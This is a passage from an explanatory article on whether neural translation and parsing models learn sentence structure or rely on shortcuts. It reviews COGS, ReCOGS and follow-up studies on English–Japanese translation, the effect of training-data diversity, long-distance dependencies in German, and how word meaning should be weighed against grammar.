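| Noun in a new role | The treasurer thanks the minister. / The minister thanks the treasurer. (In training, "treasurer" was always a subject.) | The model learned the roles of each noun separately |

What a high score shows depends partly on the target language. French passives follow the English order ("Le président a été remercié par le ministre"), so a program that copied the English word order would get them right too. The relative clauses are harder to copy, because "that" becomes "qui" in the first sentence and "que" in the second. In the pair with the advisers, "resigned" has the same form in both sentences, but the French verb is "a démissionné" for one adviser and "ont démissionné" for several. A model that matched the verb to the nearest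 noun would get both wrong.

Translating into a language with a different word order, such as Japanese, makes copying the source word order fail more often. Testers can also ask the model for a formula that states who did what.

### Nouns in new roles

Kim and Linzen (2020) took the second option in *COGS*. They started from a 1988 argument by the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", because both sentences combine the same parts by the same rules. The two sentences are in effect a swap pair, but Kim and Linzen made the test harder by controlling which roles each noun had in training.

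A model has to turn "A hedgehog ate the cake" into a formula with separate entries for the eater and the thing eaten. In the 24,155 training examples, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject, but the test includes sentences where it is the object, such as "The baby liked the hedgehog". The test covers 21 kinds of difference between training and test sentences, with 1,000 test sentences for each. An answer has to match the correct formula exactly.

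The Transformer got 96% of ordinary test sentences right but only 35% of those with a gap. The table shows some of the cases with one and with 100 training examples for each new word.

| What is new in the test | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Noun known only as a subject, now an object | 31% | 86% |
| Noun known only as an object, now a subject | 87% | 86% |
| Subject with a prepositional phrase ("The cake on the table burned") | 0% | 0% |

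The model also got 99% right when a verb that it knew only in the active appeared in the passive, so it wasn't treating every first noun as the one acting. (The training data contained passives of other verbs.)

With more examples of a noun in its old role, the model could mostly use it in a new one. But *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) points out that these cases amount to filling fixed templates. A model needs a pattern such as "noun, verb, noun" and the knowledge that any noun can go in either slot. This would also be enough for the swap pairs. The model failed completely on "the cake on the table", which doesn't fit such a template because a phrase fills the slot.

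### A model that goes by the first noun

Kumon, Matsuoka and Yanaka (2024) applied this kind of test to English-to-Japanese translation in *Evaluating Structural Generalization in Neural Machine Translation*. In Japanese, the verb comes last, and a phrase like "on the table" comes before the noun it modifies instead of after it.

They used rules to generate 43,800 training sentences and 76,000 test sentences with gaps. They allowed only one correct translation for each sentence so they could count exact matches. They trained one Transformer from scratch on the training sentences. They also used these sentences to further train Llama 2, a language model that Meta had already trained on a large amount of text. Both models translated more than 99% of ordinary test sentences correctly.

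| What is new in the test | Transformer | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Noun known only as a subject, now an object | 91% | 99% |
| Noun known only as an object, now a subject | 96% | 97% |
| Adjective in the subject | 68% | 97% |
| Prepositional phrase in the subject | 12% | 94% |
| Relative clause in the subject | 1% | 76% |

In the training data, adjectives, prepositional phrases and relative clauses modified only direct objects. The Transformer translated "A jar on the book changed" into Japanese meaning "The jar changed the jar on the book". It seems to have applied two shallow rules at once, making the first noun the subject and the noun modified by a prepositional phrase the object.

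Kumon and colleagues found more evidence of the first-noun rule when they put the same kind of subject inside a subordinate clause, where it no longer came first in the sentence. Accuracy with prepositional phrases rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, even though the sentence was more complex.

This Transformer would probably have done very well on plain swap pairs, since it handled simple sentences almost perfectly and could deal with nouns in new roles. But it had not learned that a subject can be a longer phrase. So the problem raised by the objection does occur, at least in a small model trained on artificial sentences. The Europarl models were trained on far more varied text, including many subjects with prepositional phrases, and may well have learned a better rule.

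Llama 2's scores are harder to interpret. Its earlier training text must have contained many subjects with prepositional phrases, so these weren't really new to it. Its high scores show that it could translate such sentences, but not that it could have worked out how from the other examples.

### Syntax and shortcuts in the same model

The follow-up, *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2025), examined the internals of a smaller Transformer trained on 80,000 English–Japanese sentence pairs. In the training data, prepositional phrases again modified only direct objects. The model translated 47% of sentences correctly when such a phrase modified an indirect object ("The friend gave the girl in the room a hat") and none when it modified the subject.

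Kumon and Yanaka then searched for a *subnetwork*, a part of the model that does better alone than the whole. They switched off different sets of the model's connections and kept the version that worked best. One subnetwork got 91% of the indirect-object sentences right, and another got 57% of the subject sentences right. The search was guided by other sentences of the same kinds, so the subnetworks had help that the original model lacked, but their connections came from the original training.

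To find out what the subnetworks relied on, Kumon and Yanaka erased grammatical information from the model's internal values, one layer at a time, until a simple classifier could no longer recover it. Erasing all information about where phrases begin and end reduced accuracy almost to zero. But when they erased only information about phrases modifying indirect objects, the first subnetwork still got many sentences with such phrases right. A system that built up each sentence from its phrases should have failed. They conclude that the subnetwork used syntax together with some other method, which the model had learned early in training.

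More oddly, erasing the information about phrases modifying direct objects improved the second subnetwork's performance on the subject sentences. Apparently the model had tied prepositional phrases so closely to direct objects that this knowledge hurt performance.

"Syntax or shortcut" is therefore too simple a choice. A single model can contain both, and its score doesn't show how much each contributed.

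### How much depends on the training examples

Kim and Linzen thought solving COGS would require a model with a stronger built-in bias toward structure. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) also describes structural tests as hard for purely neural networks. It cites earlier results in which Transformers reached 40.6% and systems with built-in knowledge of syntax reached 70.8%.

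Part of the difficulty comes from the tests. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) showed that incidental details of the COGS formulas strongly affect the scores. For example, the formulas number each item by its place in the sentence, and in training a noun with a prepositional phrase never had a low number. A model could fail on "The cake on the table burned" because of the numbering, even if it understood the sentence. Adding filler words such as "um" and moving some phrases to the front raised accuracy from 0% to 20.5%.

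Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, found a larger effect. COGS has about 400 nouns but only three kinds of noun phrase, and they suspected that this is why models do well with new nouns and badly with new phrases. So they added more kinds of noun phrase to the training data, without ever putting a prepositional phrase in a subject. Each row of the table includes the additions from the rows above it.

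| Training data | Accuracy on subjects with prepositional phrases |
|---|---|
| Original kinds of noun phrase | 1.7% |
| Participles in subjects ("a dog eating a bone") | 6.2% |
| Participles in objects too | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

Adding more sentences of the old kinds made no difference, and the first row already includes them, so the later gains didn't come from more text. The verb tenses were a control, because they add variety but no new kinds of noun phrase. They raised accuracy by four points, well within the variation between training runs.

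The rise from 6.2% to 16.8% looks strange because phrases in objects helped the model with subjects. Moisio and colleagues explain that the training data must contain different kinds of phrase in the same positions before a model can learn that they are interchangeable. If participles occur only in subjects and prepositional phrases only in objects, the data contain no evidence that they belong to one category.

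These results are good evidence that Transformers can learn structure, but it is risky to assume that a particular model has learned it, because the same design scored 1.7% or 92.4% depending on its training examples.

Some researchers consider such tests unfair because the training data never shows that a subject can contain a prepositional phrase. Moisio and colleagues reply that people easily understand long subjects whose exact structure they have never encountered. That is true, but people hear simpler examples first. In a sample of speech to children, Kim and Linzen found prepositional phrases in 13 subjects and over 100 objects. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people could generalize from objects to subjects without hearing any such subjects.

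### Related words that are far apart

Choshen and Abend also searched real text for sentences where related words are far apart, unlike those in the swap pairs. Some of these sentences contained verbs that split in two. The German "trat" normally means "stepped", but "trat ihm in wahnsinniger Wut entgegen" means roughly "confronted him in a mad rage", so a translator has to notice "entgegen" at the end to translate "trat" correctly.

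They used a parser to find such sentences in a collection of about 51,000 sentence pairs from books and 3,000 from news. They also collected sentences in which a word and its translation were at least five places apart. On the news sentences in this second group, the Transformer's BLEU score for German to English was 22.7, compared with 28.2 for the whole news set.

BLEU scores for different sentences are hard to compare, so two people also checked whether the separated words were translated correctly. The translations were correct in 60% of cases with one word in between, 54% with two and 38% with five. Sentence length doesn't seem to explain the problem, because random samples of ordinary sentences with the same lengths all got higher BLEU scores than the German-to-English test sets.

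A Transformer that can undo a fixed scrambling of 18 words still has trouble when the distance between two related words changes from sentence to sentence. Most of these sentences don't test subjects and objects, and some of the errors must come from unfamiliar idioms, but a few involve roles directly. In their later work on a decoder that also builds a syntax tree, Choshen and Abend give a German phrase meaning "the group to whom the plan is aimed". The ordinary Transformer translated it as "the group aimed at the plan", while the tree-building model translated it correctly.

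The tree improved scores on most of these test sets, and the advantage didn't shrink when both models were larger. For the larger models translating into German, most gains were less than one BLEU point, so the tree was far from a complete solution.

### When word meaning is good evidence

All of these tests treat grammar as the right basis for an answer and word meaning as a distraction, but in ordinary translation meaning is often the better guide. In "The man noticed the girl in the house", the phrase "in the house" could describe the girl or the noticing. Kumon and colleagues always attached the phrase to the noun in such cases, which makes scoring possible but isn't what a good translator would do.

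The same applies to subjects and objects. The grammar of "Die Zeitung liest das Kind" allows either the newspaper or the child to be reading, but word order favors the newspaper. If the subject comes first in 86% of such clauses, as Reinig and Markert's figures for German suggest, the odds are about 6 to 1. But suppose that children are 1,000 times as likely to read newspapers as the reverse. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, a reader can combine them by dividing:

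1,000 / 6 ≈ 167,

or 167 to 1 in favor of the child. A system that ignored word meaning would get this sentence wrong.

A model is wrong to let word meaning override clear grammar. In "Der Mann beißt den Hund" ("The man bites the dog"), both articles show that the man is doing the biting. Suppose dogs bite men 100 times as often as men bite dogs, but a writer would mix up both articles only once in 10,000 sentences. The odds are then 10,000 to 100, or 100 to 1, that the man bit the dog.

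People weigh both kinds of evidence too, as when they assume that someone who says "The bone chewed the dog" has misspoken.

A balanced swap pair is a fair test even for a system that works this way, because sensible use of word meaning never lowers its score.

A perfect score, however, doesn't show that a system gives grammar enough weight. A system could treat English word order as 50 to 1 evidence for which noun is the subject. It would get every balanced pair right, because the words themselves favor neither reading. But if the words in "The man bit the dog" favored the opposite reading by 100 to 1, the system would translate the sentence as "The dog bit the man".
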